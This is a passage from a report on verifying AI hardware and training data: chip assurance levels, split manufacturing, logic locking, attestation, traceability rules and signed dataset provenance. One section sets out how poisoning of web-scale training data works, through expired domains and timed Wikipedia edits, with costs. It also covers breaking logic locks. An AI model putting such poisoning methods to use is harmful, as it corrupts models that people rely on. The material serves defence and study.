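LoA1 covers cheap attacks that would be very useful to an adversary, since these are the most likely. Each higher level adds protection against attacks that are more expensive or less useful. A chip can therefore meet LoA1 with no defence against a single bribed engineer who holds a clearance. Collusion between a designer, a manufacturer and an integrator, which Rekhi and colleagues scored 10 out of 10, would be covered only at LoA2 or LoA3, depending on how hard each company is to penetrate.

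Two of the definitions matter particularly for AI chips. The NSA counts any foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain as an easy way in, so even at the lowest level, LoA1, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung count as possible routes for an attack. Published research counts as public technology, so an attack can come within LoA1's scope when somebody publishes a paper on it, and a chip that met the level last year might not meet it now, even if the chip is the same.

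The NSA, which helped found the Trusted Foundry programme, uses security clearances to separate easy access from difficult access. But it acknowledges that the government has no specific way of assessing whether a person is likely to commit sabotage. It accepts redundancy as an equally valid safeguard, so a company could instead have two engineers check the same work independently.

### The 2026 guidance for ASICs

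On 25 August 2026 the NSA applied the scheme to ASICs in two reports, a catalogue of threats and a guide to LoA1. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) says the guides for each level will rate the threats in the catalogue by the five factors.

IC News names four of the catalogue's 18 categories: design requirements, computer systems, design software, and design blocks from outside suppliers. Rambus gives a longer list of points where an adversary could get in, which seems to match most of the remaining categories. It adds the chip's code, the scripts that run the design software, the netlist, the foundry's process information, the physical layout and its handover to the foundry. It also lists the later stages of wafer manufacturing, testing, loading chip-specific data, cutting wafers into chips, packaging and delivery, as well as the user documentation.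 By comparison, the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the LoA3 guide for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), covers ten threats. The buyer configures an FPGA's circuits after manufacture, so the factory never receives the final design.

Many of the protections apply where engineers design the chip. They include limits on who can open or change each file, protected computers for design work, controlled storage for each version, and criteria that a file must meet before the next team accepts it. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* adds that buyers must treat licensed encryption blocks as untrusted and verify them independently, and that after the layout goes to the foundry, engineers must compare it with the version they approved. PQShield, which sells encryption designs, calls these measures requirements, but that may be too strong, because IC News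 reports that the LoA1 guide lets users choose among several options.

According to Rambus, under the new guidance military programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, in line with DoD Instruction 5200.44. They should also add checks on any stage, from design to delivery, that an accredited supplier doesn't handle.

The exclusion of multi-chip modules is a serious gap for AI accelerators. Rambus reports that 3D packaging is also outside the guidance's primary scope, though parts of the guidance may still apply. Rambus has a commercial interest in pointing out such gaps, and the summaries by IC News and Jamison don't mention them. If Rambus is right, the guidance was not written for the way companies build accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists an accelerator's separable parts as compute chiplets, memory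 chiplets and the interposer, which is the layer of wiring that connects them. It warns of risks at the connections. The processor and the memory could each pass every check while an altered interposer copied the data moving between them.

According to Rambus, the guidance also excludes the software that runs on the chip, including its built-in start-up software, and mostly excludes secrecy. A chip could therefore meet LoA1 and still run malicious start-up code.

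The NSA's list of published reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes guides for FPGAs at all three levels of assurance, but for ASICs only at the first. The cluster in the invented example would therefore have no ASIC guide to follow for its LoA2 parts. In 2022 the NSA also planned guides for off-the-shelf chips, but none has appeared on the list. That matters because most buyers get their accelerators off the shelf.

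Buyers would also struggle to run the design checks on a whole accelerator. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of how language models could help, finds that engineers still rely on labour-intensive simulation and mathematical checks. Its case study focuses on one control module of an accelerator design that Nvidia has published. A commercial accelerator is far larger, and the company that owns the design keeps it secret.

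### The NDIA plan for commercial foundries

Five years before the NSA defined its levels, a working group of defence contractors, chip companies and officials proposed something similar. This group also warned of a crisis because accredited foundries had fallen behind. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) recommends three "trust levels", based on how much damage a compromise would do and how dangerous the chip's surroundings are. The programme that needs the chip would choose the level, and its contractor would submit a plan for reaching it at an early design review. An accredited foundry would become one option among several.

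The group says that a customer who must keep a chip's logic secret has to use an accredited foundry, because staff at a commercial factory can copy the design at every stage. The customer may be able to have an accredited foundry make the secret part as a separate chip and order the rest commercially. The group warns that this design costs more to develop, that the exposed connections between the chips may reduce performance and security, and that someone could still plant a Trojan in the commercial chip.

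If the logic isn't secret, the main remaining danger is that someone in the factory adds to it. The group proposes stripping some finished chips layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, and comparing the pictures with the original layout. It estimates that each check would cost $100,000 to $500,000 and considers the method ready for sensitive programmes. It also suggests checking chips from accredited foundries this way.

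The plan appears to need little staff time to administer. NDIA estimates three to five person-years to set it up, one a year to keep the technical guide current, and two for each new chip, split between the contractor and DMEA. These figures leave out the inspections and any redesign. It is also hard to tell from them why a commercial foundry would cooperate with a customer who places tiny orders. NDIA acknowledges in a later paper that this kind of assurance needs significant investment and incentives throughout the supply chain.

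### Splitting a chip between two foundries

Inspection can only find a change after someone has made it. Split manufacturing is meant to prevent the change. One foundry makes the transistors and another adds the upper wiring, so the first foundry sees millions of small circuits but not how they connect. It therefore has trouble working out where a Trojan would be useful.

NDIA concluded in 2017 that splitting a chip's manufacture between two foundries would not be practical in the near future. The second foundry has to line up its masks precisely with the layers the first one made, and use materials that bond to them and survive the heat. Each pair of foundries in effect creates a new manufacturing process, which engineers must develop and test. Customers also expect ready-made design blocks that work on a process, and a new pair of foundries would start with none. One industry executive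 estimated that companies spend about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC alone. The two foundries would also have to share some of their most closely guarded information.

Split manufacturing hides less of a chip's design than it seems to. Suppose the split cuts 20 wires, and the first foundry has to match 20 loose ends on one side with 20 on the other. There are 20 × 19 × … × 1 possible answers, or about 2.4 × 10^18. But design software puts connected circuits close together to keep the wires short. If distance narrows each loose end to two likely partners, at most 2^20 combinations remain, or about a million, which a computer can test quickly. Researchers call using distance to guess the connections a proximity attack. Designers can resist it by moving circuits apart or sending more wires through the upper layers, but longer wires make the chip slower and increase its power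 use.

A foundry could also sabotage chips without understanding the circuit, for example by making all the transistors slightly weaker so that the chips fail early. The NSA would class this as a blind attack and require protection only at LoA3. And if a corrupt designer puts a Trojan in the chip, both foundries will build their halves as designed.

### Locking the design

Logic locking lets one foundry make the whole chip without knowing the secret key that the chip needs to work. The designer adds gates at chosen points, each controlled by one bit of the key. A wrong bit flips the signal at its gate, and the chip gives wrong answers. A lock with 128 such gates has 2^128 possible keys. The foundry can see every gate, but the owner loads the key into the chip's memory only after manufacture.

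Locking makes it harder for a foundry to sell surplus chips, because they won't work without the key. It also gives some protection against Trojans, since a saboteur can't be sure what the locked circuit does. But the extra gates take up space, use power and can slow the chip. The owner also needs a secure place to load the keys, and anyone who works there can steal them.

The main weakness is that an attacker may be able to get a working chip with the key already inside. They can then use software to find an input for which different keys would give different answers, feed it to the working chip, and discard every key that doesn't match the chip's answer. If each test eliminates half of the remaining keys, 128 tests are enough to find a 128-bit key. Researchers have broken many locked test circuits this way. Designers responded with locks for which each test rules out very few keys, but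 a chip with the wrong key then gives the right answer almost all the time. That defeats much of the purpose, because such a surplus chip may still be worth selling.

An attacker can also try to read the key directly from a working chip. Foundries already have the fine probes, electron microscopes and laser microscopes this requires, because they use them to find out why chips fail. Locking is therefore better suited to a military chip that outsiders can't buy than to an accelerator on general sale.

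Designers can also disguise circuits with gates that look alike but do different things. NDIA considered this suitable only for chips that no government is likely to attack, because it deters copying but doesn't prevent it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests building important parts of AI chips from reconfigurable circuitry, where performance allows, and varying the design between chips. An adversary who defeated one version could then attack only a fraction of the chips.

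### Tiers that rival countries could share

Since each of these methods has gaps, Ilhan and colleagues at Oxford propose using several at once, with stricter assurance for more critical chips. Verifiers would prioritize the products and stages of work where a successful attack would do the most damage. This resembles the NSA's scheme, but it is meant to work between countries, including geopolitical rivals. The proposal includes neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share production data without revealing trade secrets.

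A neutral authority would address the objection that accreditation by DMEA persuades only people who trust the US government. Agreeing on the tiers would be harder, because the NSA ranks systems by potential harm to the United States, and a Chinese official has no reason to adopt that ranking. The US and Chinese governments might agree on a measure both could observe, such as a data centre's computing power, and require the strictest checks on chips in the largest data centres.

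Ilhan and colleagues hope to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed". Coleman reports that the Air Force panel found the opposite, that nobody can measure assurance, and called "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer. Both positions are partly right. A verifier can measure how many chips an inspector examined and how often the inspector finds a planted fault. But nobody can measure how likely it is that an intelligence service has recruited a particular designer, and overall confidence depends on both.

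### From one lot to the next

Defenders of accreditation can reply that evidence about one lot may not apply to the next. A lot is a batch of wafers, usually 25, that moves through the factory together. Inspectors destroy the chips they examine, so they have to infer the condition of the others. If every wafer in the lot went through the same masks, one clean sample is good evidence that the masks for that lot were clean, but it is weak evidence about a lot made six months later. NDIA notes that foundries replace masks as they wear out, which gives an attacker with a copy of the design a chance to slip an altered version into the mask shop.

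Suppose a customer orders 50 lots and inspects five at random, and that inspecting a lot always reveals whether its mask was altered. If an attacker alters a mask that the foundry then uses for the last 25 lots, the customer has a 97.5% chance of catching it. If the attacker alters only one lot, the chance drops to 10%, and the customer would have to inspect 48 lots to raise it above 95%. Random inspection therefore works well against a lasting change but badly against an attacker who needs only a few bad chips and knows which lot will reach the target.

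A customer could inspect every lot of accelerators, but it would be expensive. NDIA put the cost at about $200,000 for a chip measuring 5 by 5 millimetres. The main piece of silicon in a large accelerator is about 800 square millimetres, 32 times the area. If the cost rises in proportion to area, each inspection would cost $6.4 million. A lot of 25 wafers yields perhaps 1,500 such chips, so inspection would add over $4,000 to the cost of each chip, not including checks of the memory or packaging. This is a rough estimate based on 2017 prices. Automation may have lowered the cost since then, and the finer features of newer chips may have raised it.

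Checking factory data is a cheaper way to cover every lot. If one lot waited six hours longer than the others between two steps, an analyst could send chips from that lot to be examined. But the data come from the foundry, which could falsify them to hide tampering. An accreditor would say that somebody still has to vet the people who run the measuring equipment.

But accreditation has a similar problem with time, because an employee who was honest at one annual review may take a bribe before the next. Coleman reports that the panel called the choice between the two methods a false one and wanted both for the most sensitive chips. For other chips, it thought the best approach depended on the factory. Old plants with little automation produce little useful data, so checks on people matter more there. In leading-edge plants, where machines do most of the work and record every step, the panel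 expected extra controls on people to cost a lot and add little.

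## The case for identity and records that travel with each chip

A cloud company that buys thousands of accelerators can't determine whether a particular unit is genuine from the foundry's accreditation or the inspection of a sample. Many companies may have handled the unit since it left the factory. Cloud providers and the industry bodies that work on traceability therefore want each chip to carry an identity that is hard to copy, along with a record of its history. A buyer could then check every unit without destroying any.

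Engineers from Google and Microsoft made this case on 27 January 2026 at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) argued that customers rely on a cloud provider's hardware to keep their data secret and unaltered, so the provider must verify that the hardware is authentic, which it can't do alone. A speaker from HP listed five uses for traceability: quality, digital security, physical security, regulation and sourcing. IBM's speaker described a way to detect tampering from measurements made during fabrication, which is closer to inspection than to identity.

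### From a secret to a signed report

Cloud providers need help because a chip's identity begins in the factory, where the chip gets a secret number during manufacture or testing. A machine on the test floor can generate the number and burn it into the chip's fuses, tiny links that change permanently when a current passes through them. The chip can also generate the number itself, which is safer because a number generated on another machine may leave a copy there.

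The chip then calculates a pair of keys from the secret and releases only the public one. The maker signs a certificate linking this public key to a particular chip, such as accelerator number 4711. The signing step needs as much protection as the secret does, because a dishonest employee who can slip an extra public key into the queue can get a genuine certificate for a fake device.

When the machine starts, the root of trust hashes the firmware, the built-in software that operates the hardware. These hashes are called measurements. The buyer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measurements. Without the random number, a dishonest seller could record one good report and keep replaying it.

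Finally, the buyer checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values, which are hashes of the firmware versions the maker has approved. If a distributor has installed altered firmware, its hash won't match any of them. A version with a security flaw will still pass if the maker has approved it.

### Secrets from variations in the silicon

Some chips use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret key from small, random differences between chips, so the key doesn't have to be stored. In a common type, the chip derives the key from the contents of a block of memory when the power comes on. Each memory cell tends to start as a 0 or a 1 because of slight imbalances between its transistors. The key exists only while the chip is using it, so a thief who takes the chip apart with the power off can't read it.

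However, some cells start differently each time. If a key has 128 bits and each cell has a 5% chance of flipping, the chance that all 128 are correct is 0.95^128, or about 0.14%, so the key would almost always be wrong. Designers therefore use several cells for each bit and store correction data. If the chip takes a majority vote among 15 cells for each bit, and the cells err independently, the key fails about once in 40,000 starts. Heat and ageing make errors more frequent, so real designs need a larger margin.

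Researchers with laboratory equipment have read the PUF pattern from one chip and reproduced it in another, so PUFs are not strictly "unclonable." A PUF also doesn't replace the certificate, because the maker still has to record which public key came from which chip, and the buyer still has to trust that record.

### An open root of trust

If every chip maker designs its own root of trust and keeps the design secret, a cloud provider has to assess dozens of them with little information. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to give data-centre chips a shared root of trust whose design anyone can read. Caliptra is a block of circuitry with its own firmware, and chip designers are supposed to copy it unchanged into their products. In the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) reports that outside firms check the design mathematically and that the project publishes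 its tests and results.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification from the industry group that maintains the design, shows how the block ties a chip's identity to its software. At each stage of starting up, the chip combines its current secret with the measurement of the next program to get a new secret:

new secret = F(old secret, hash of next program)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from the new secret to the old one. If someone alters the program, the hash changes, the chip calculates a different key, and the old certificate no longer matches.

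The factory burns a 512-bit seed for the first secret into the chip's fuses, scrambled with a key that is part of the chip's logic. Anyone who reads the fuses also needs that key to recover the seed. CHIPS Alliance also provides fuses for another 256 bits of randomness. If the buyer adds these bits after delivery, a copy of the factory's secret is not enough to calculate the keys that depend on both.

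Large buyers want to rely less on chipmakers' certificates. Google and AMD engineers are due to present a method for this at an industry summit in mid-October 2026. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), a data-centre operator would install its own identity certificate on a chip after the chip has proved which device it is and what firmware it is running. At present, installing such a certificate requires a separate arrangement with each vendor. The operator would still rely on the vendor's "birth identity" to identify the chip the first time, so a chip that got a false certificate in the factory could also get one from the operator.

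### Attestation of current accelerators

Buyers can already get attestations from AI hardware. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares the roots of trust behind Nvidia's Hopper processors, Google's TPU v5p and Microsoft's cloud servers. CENSUS, a security company, tested attestation on Google Cloud machines that combined Nvidia H100 accelerators with Intel processors, using open-source tools and the attestation services that Nvidia and Intel offer. Those services are convenient, but relying on them means that each company verifies its own chips.

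Apple has tried to reduce this dependence in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* commits the company to publishing measurements of all the service's code in a log that nobody can edit without detection. A user's phone sends data only to servers whose measurements match the log. Outside researchers can therefore examine the software that the servers attest to running, instead of having to trust the reference values.

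Apple's Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. It now also uses Nvidia accelerators and Intel processors in Google's data centres, where Apple has less control over the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that an attacker could use to steal data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker would have to defeat each root of trust, unless they share a weakness, such as a flaw in the same licensed design block. Apple was still introducing some of these protections during a summer preview.

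These systems run finished models, but a developer could use similar reports as evidence about a training run.

### Photographing servers before sealing them

Attestation gives no direct evidence about passive parts of a server. If someone solders a listening device to a circuit board, the processor may still start normally and sign a correct report. Apple therefore also checks its own servers physically. Staff inventory the components and take high-resolution images of them, then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering.

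When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams validate it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's keys only after these checks. An outside auditor also examines the controls on this process, and Apple has published quarterly reports of those examinations since July 2025. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services.

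Images of components can reveal an extra part, a substituted part or fresh solder. Detecting a few altered transistors inside a processor would require far finer images, and Apple's method would have no basis for flagging a Trojan that was present when the first picture was taken. Apple accepts that a sophisticated attacker might get a small number of compromised servers past its checks. It encrypts each request for only a few servers, and the system that picks them can't identify the user. One compromised server would therefore give an attacker a small, random share of the traffic and no way to choose a victim.

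That works well against a single altered chip because millions of people make separate requests. It would help much less in a training run, where thousands of accelerators work on the same model and one bad unit may be enough to copy or corrupt something valuable.

### Records from the wafer to the data centre

Buyers need a record of each chip's history as well as its key. An accelerator pulled from a scrapped server and sold as new still has a genuine key and certificate, so the buyer would discover the fraud only by finding a record of an earlier sale. SEMI reports that Prabhu Jayanna of AMD has called for every major step, from wafer fabrication to distribution, to leave a permanent record that others can search. He also wants independent auditors to review the records, so that buyers don't have to rely on a maker's description of itself.

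For an AI accelerator, this record would combine the histories of many parts. A hypothetical accelerator might have a processor, eight stacks of memory and a wiring layer that connects them. Each of these ten parts has its own factory, production lot and test results, and the packager has to link all ten histories to one serial number. If each history has a 1% chance of containing an error, about one accelerator in ten will have an error somewhere in its record. But if a memory maker later finds a fault in one lot, the records would show which accelerators contain memory from that lot.

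NIST has been trying to get companies to agree on such records for several years. In April 2024 it brought together more than 250 specialists, who submitted over 120 ideas. *CHIPS R&D Semiconductor Supply Chain Trust and Assurance Data Standards Workshop* reports that the group's first priority was a shared vocabulary for tracing materials and data through a chip's whole life. They also asked for better identifiers, a searchable database of existing standards, and a framework to align them. The standards to map included SEMI's T23 and IPC-1782, which comes from another electronics trade body.

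The participants also wanted standard provenance certificates that state who made a chip, where they made it, and where the input materials came from. For critical systems, the user should be able to verify these statements independently. NIST supports the proposal with an estimate that counterfeits account for about half of known malicious attacks on the chip supply chain. That is a strong reason for better identification, although the estimate can't include undiscovered Trojans.

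A second workshop, in April 2025, made traceability the industry's top goal for both the next year and 2028–2029. NIST was drafting a general framework for tracing manufactured goods, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) commented on the second public draft that October. The January 2026 workshop then brought in companies that buy chips. NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* lists speakers from carmakers, cloud companies and the US government, and a talk on SEMI's "Phase 0" traceability project.

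*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that buyers and sellers broadly agreed that no company can solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one. Companies were willing to agree on terms and formats but reluctant to reveal proprietary data. They did not agree on who should pay, and NIST expects consumers to bear most of the cost eventually.

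The cloud group wanted to agree within six months on the minimum information each record should contain, then run a trial that would also estimate the cost. The carmakers' group asked how anyone would verify data from foreign suppliers. The government group wanted rules that force suppliers to identify themselves with standard company numbers, and said officials would have to show they were willing to enforce or reward adoption. In May 2026 NIST was about to start on a prototype but hadn't decided whether it would cover the whole chain or one segment. It will probably hold a workshop on progress in spring 2027. The industry has working methods for identifying devices but is still deciding what a common record of a device's history should include.

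### Finding chips that have gone missing

Governments also have reason to want identities and records for chips. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume officials can detect diversion through third countries and check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing either.

Device keys would help in a case like the alleged Super Micro scheme, where prosecutors say that smugglers showed an inspector fake equipment. The inspector could have sent each machine a random number to sign, and a dummy would have had no certified key to sign it with. A better-prepared smuggler might connect the dummy to the internet and pass the number to the real accelerator in China. The inspector could cut the connection or time the answer. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.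 Timing would work only if the inspector knew precisely how long the chip takes to sign.

Neither method helps when the chip's maker doesn't know who the chip is for. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The silicon matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped shipments to it. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. The US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

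TSMC's production records could all have been accurate. TSMC made the dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) to a customer's design and delivered them as ordered. Records later helped connect the dies to Sophgo, but the discovery came from opening a finished product. To prevent the sale, TSMC would have needed to know who was behind the order or recognise from the layout what the chip was for.

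### The foundry due-diligence rule

In January 2025, the Commerce Department responded with a rule that places less weight on the customer's word. It covers logic chips made with processes of roughly 16 nm or more advanced. When a foundry or packager wants to export one, officials presume that it is a restricted AI chip, which needs a licence for many destinations. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

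1. An approved or authorised company designed the chip.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators use, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the density of its process by the area of the silicon. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 600 square millimetres counts as 60 billion, and any die over 300 square millimetres fails the basic test. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari.

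This test is hard to evade with false paperwork, because a foundry can measure a die whatever the customer calls it. Involving the packager also matters, because a designer could otherwise order several small dies and have someone else combine them into a large processor. Under this rule, Sophgo couldn't have overcome the presumption just by describing its chip as something other than an AI processor. The route through authorised designers is more vulnerable, because it depends on the foundry learning who really controls a company.

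The department issued the foundry rule as an interim final rule, which took effect at once but can still change after public comment. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind a much broader rule on AI chip exports, issued the same week as the foundry rule, but it left the foundry rule in place. At first, designers based in Taiwan and many US-allied countries counted as authorised automatically if they had no parent company in a restricted country. Under the rule's original timetable, this ended on 13 April 2026, after which designers had to apply for approval. Applying gave them authorised status for 180 days.

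### An authentic key on an altered chip

The due-diligence rule concerns who ordered a chip and how large the chip is. It wasn't meant to detect hardware Trojans, and device identity can't detect them either. A chip built from a corrupted design still gets a secret and a certificate, measures its firmware correctly, and signs the result. An authentic key shows who certified the device, but not whether its circuits match the intended design.

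Caliptra's openness closes only a tiny part of this gap. According to Bryankel, the whole block has about 1.64 million logic gates. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01% of the transistors in an H100. Reviewers can study the published design, but it doesn't show them the rest of the accelerator or whether a foundry built the block as published. A change to the block would be especially damaging because a corrupted root of trust could sign false measurements.

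The CHIPS Alliance specification for Caliptra leaves the companies that use the design responsible for foundry integration, physical countermeasures, testing after manufacture, and factory security when secrets are loaded. It also excludes attacks that open the chip's package. These limits are reasonable for a shared component, but they matter more if governments give it a larger role. Ansari describes a proposal to use a design such as Caliptra in a processor that would monitor everything going into and out of an AI chip and enforce limits on its use.

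Identity can still make physical inspection more useful. A verifier who has a complete list of serial numbers can pick chips at random instead of accepting the ones a supplier offers. If an inspector finds a Trojan in one of them, the production records show which other chips came from the same masks and where they went.

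## The case for signed and published data records

Unlike an accelerator, which has a serial number, a page copied from the web comes with little more than an address. Several standards groups and legislatures therefore want developers to record where each dataset came from and what happened to it, sign the record so that any change can be detected, and publish a summary.

The best argument for signing and publishing data records is that developers can do it now, at any scale. One processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte per second, so 100 cores could fingerprint a 300-terabyte collection in under an hour if storage can supply the data that fast. Balan and colleagues found that nobody had built a pipeline that users could verify cryptographically from the raw data to the model's answers, so a developer who waits for one will have no evidence to show in the meantime.

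### What goes into a record

In *Data and Trust Alliance Release* (2023), the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed eight standards for describing a dataset. They cover the data's source, legal rights, privacy protection, date, type, method of generation, intended use, and lineage (the earlier datasets it came from and the changes made to them). Each record also has a unique identifier. Version 1.0.0 divides these topics into 22 fields, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to a demonstration of the standards.

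An invented record for a collection of recipes might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 4,000 cooking websites, list attached | The list of addresses |
| Date | Collected 3–9 March 2026 | A timestamp from an outside service |
| Method | Copied by the developer's own crawler | The crawler's logs and the websites' logs |
| Rights | Open licences for 3,100 sites, a contract for the other 900 | The licences and the contract |
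| Processing | Duplicates and very short pages removed, leaving 800,000 of 1.2 million pages | The filtering program, and hashes of the data before and after |
| Restrictions | No resale | The contract |

An auditor can check the processing entry by rerunning the filter and comparing the hashes. The other entries depend on documents or on somebody's word. The AI Alliance, which collects open datasets, asks contributors to affirm that they own the data or have the owner's permission to share them. The recorded promise may be useful in court, but it doesn't establish who owns the data.

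The standards body OASIS is turning the Alliance's work into a formal standard. OASIS (2025) announced a committee whose backers include Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. The committee approved a draft in May 2026 with six votes, one more than it needed (OASIS, 2026). The public had until 12 June to comment (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

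The committee's plans seem to suit company databases better than web crawls. OASIS's *Call for Participation* proposes labels for individual databases, tables and columns, which would help a bank find out where its customer data came from. A crawl of a billion pages has no columns to label, and its pages have many different owners. IBM tested the standards in the process it uses to approve data for purposes such as training its Granite models. That experience is relevant, although IBM also helped write the standards.

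### When a page changes after someone has indexed it

An accurate record that lists web addresses can become misleading within a year. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets contain only addresses and captions, because storing or republishing the pictures would be expensive or legally risky. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion such entries. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, often long after the maintainer compiled the list. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

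The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, a share that earlier work had found to be enough for some poisoning attacks. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets in the study.

A stored hash exposes this kind of change. Suppose a web page contains only the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", without a full stop. In January a dataset's maintainer downloads the page and records its address and SHA-256 hash, which begins d7a8fbb3. In June the site's owner adds the full stop. A developer who downloads the page in July gets a hash that begins ef537f25. The hashes differ, so the developer's software discards the page. It would also have discarded the page if an attacker had bought the domain and replaced the sentence with poisoned text, because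 comparing hashes reveals that the page changed but not whether the change matters.

This works only if the maintainer calculated the hash before the attack, the attacker can't edit the list of hashes, and the developer actually compares them. Signing the list meets the second condition. Developers can easily overlook the third. Two of the ten datasets already came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each of these two datasets checked them. The maintainers of six datasets have since followed the researchers' recommendation to publish hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download tool.

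Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose 62% of the surviving images, probably mostly because websites had resized or recompressed them. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match a perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence.

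A hash also doesn't help if the page was already bad when the maintainer saved it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and the researchers could predict roughly when the software would copy each article. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before that moment. Volunteers might remove the edit an hour later, but it would stay in the snapshot, and every later hash check would pass. The researchers estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if nothing else stopped the attacker, though they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. They propose holding back each snapshot while moderators review recent edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%.

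### Binding the record to the files

A signature ties a record to particular files only if it covers the files' hashes as well as the description. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed a standard for attaching signed histories, called manifests, to photographs and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets and models. A photograph can carry its manifest inside the image file, but most datasets are text or binary files that have no place for one, so the manifest goes in a separate file.

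If a dataset has many files, the manifest can list the address and hash of each. Anyone who changes a file would then have to alter the list to hide the change, which would invalidate the signature.

A manifest can also refer to other manifests. C2PA recommends that a fine-tuned model's manifest name both the original model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients". If developers followed this advice, a reader could trace a model back through earlier versions to the data behind each one. C2PA also suggests separate records for the small batches of data used in training, because an attacker can influence a model by changing the order of the data without altering any files.

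A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of hashes for LAION-5B's five billion images would take up 160 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space needed for the images themselves. A developer who doesn't want to publish the whole list can build a Merkle tree by hashing the hashes together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash is left to publish. The developer can later show that an image was on the list by supplying the 33 other hashes needed to compute the published hash from that image, which take up about a kilobyte.

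Software companies already use machine-readable parts lists, called software bills of materials, to track the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing and finds that the existing formats leave out much of what matters about datasets and models. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can list a data file and its hash but can't properly express what the file was for. A list might include two files without showing that the developer trained the model on one and tested it on the other. *TAIBOM* proposes signed records that link each dataset to a particular training configuration and the resulting model.

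Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extend CycloneDX in a similar way, using software agents to compile the list while a program runs. The system reproduced its records and results with 98.7% fidelity in a simulated research environment, using a model that predicts cancer outcomes. That is encouraging for medical research, but the model was tiny compared with a large language model. The format also protects training data less than it protects the model. Its added fields include SHA-256 hashes of the model file and the results, but the field for training data describes the sources and the conditions for using them. Radanliev and colleagues warn that an attacker can forge an unsigned bill of materials, and they cite research in which different tools produced different lists for the same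 software.

A signer can still replace a signed record later. *Atlas* (2025) therefore has each stage of the pipeline send signed records to a shared log, where outsiders can look them up. If the log accepts only additions, a developer who wants to change an entry has to add a second one, and anyone can see both.

Signing is most common at the end of the chain, when developers release the finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format that lists the hash of every file in a model and puts one signature on the whole list. Nvidia has used it since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its online catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers can verify that a download is complete and unaltered. But Nvidia signs each model just before publication, and the format treats details of the training as optional. One of the signed models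 is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Nvidia's signature shows that the files are the ones Nvidia released, but it provides little assurance about the data Meta collected.

### Comparing datasets without sharing them

An ordinary hash can show that two datasets differ but not by how much. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* describes a tool that estimates how much two datasets overlap, even if their owners won't show them to each other.

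Datasig hashes every item in a dataset, scrambles the hashes in 400 different ways, and keeps the smallest value each time. Those 400 values are the fingerprint. For datasets A and B, the chance that any one of the values matches is

J = (items in both A and B) / (items in A or B or both).

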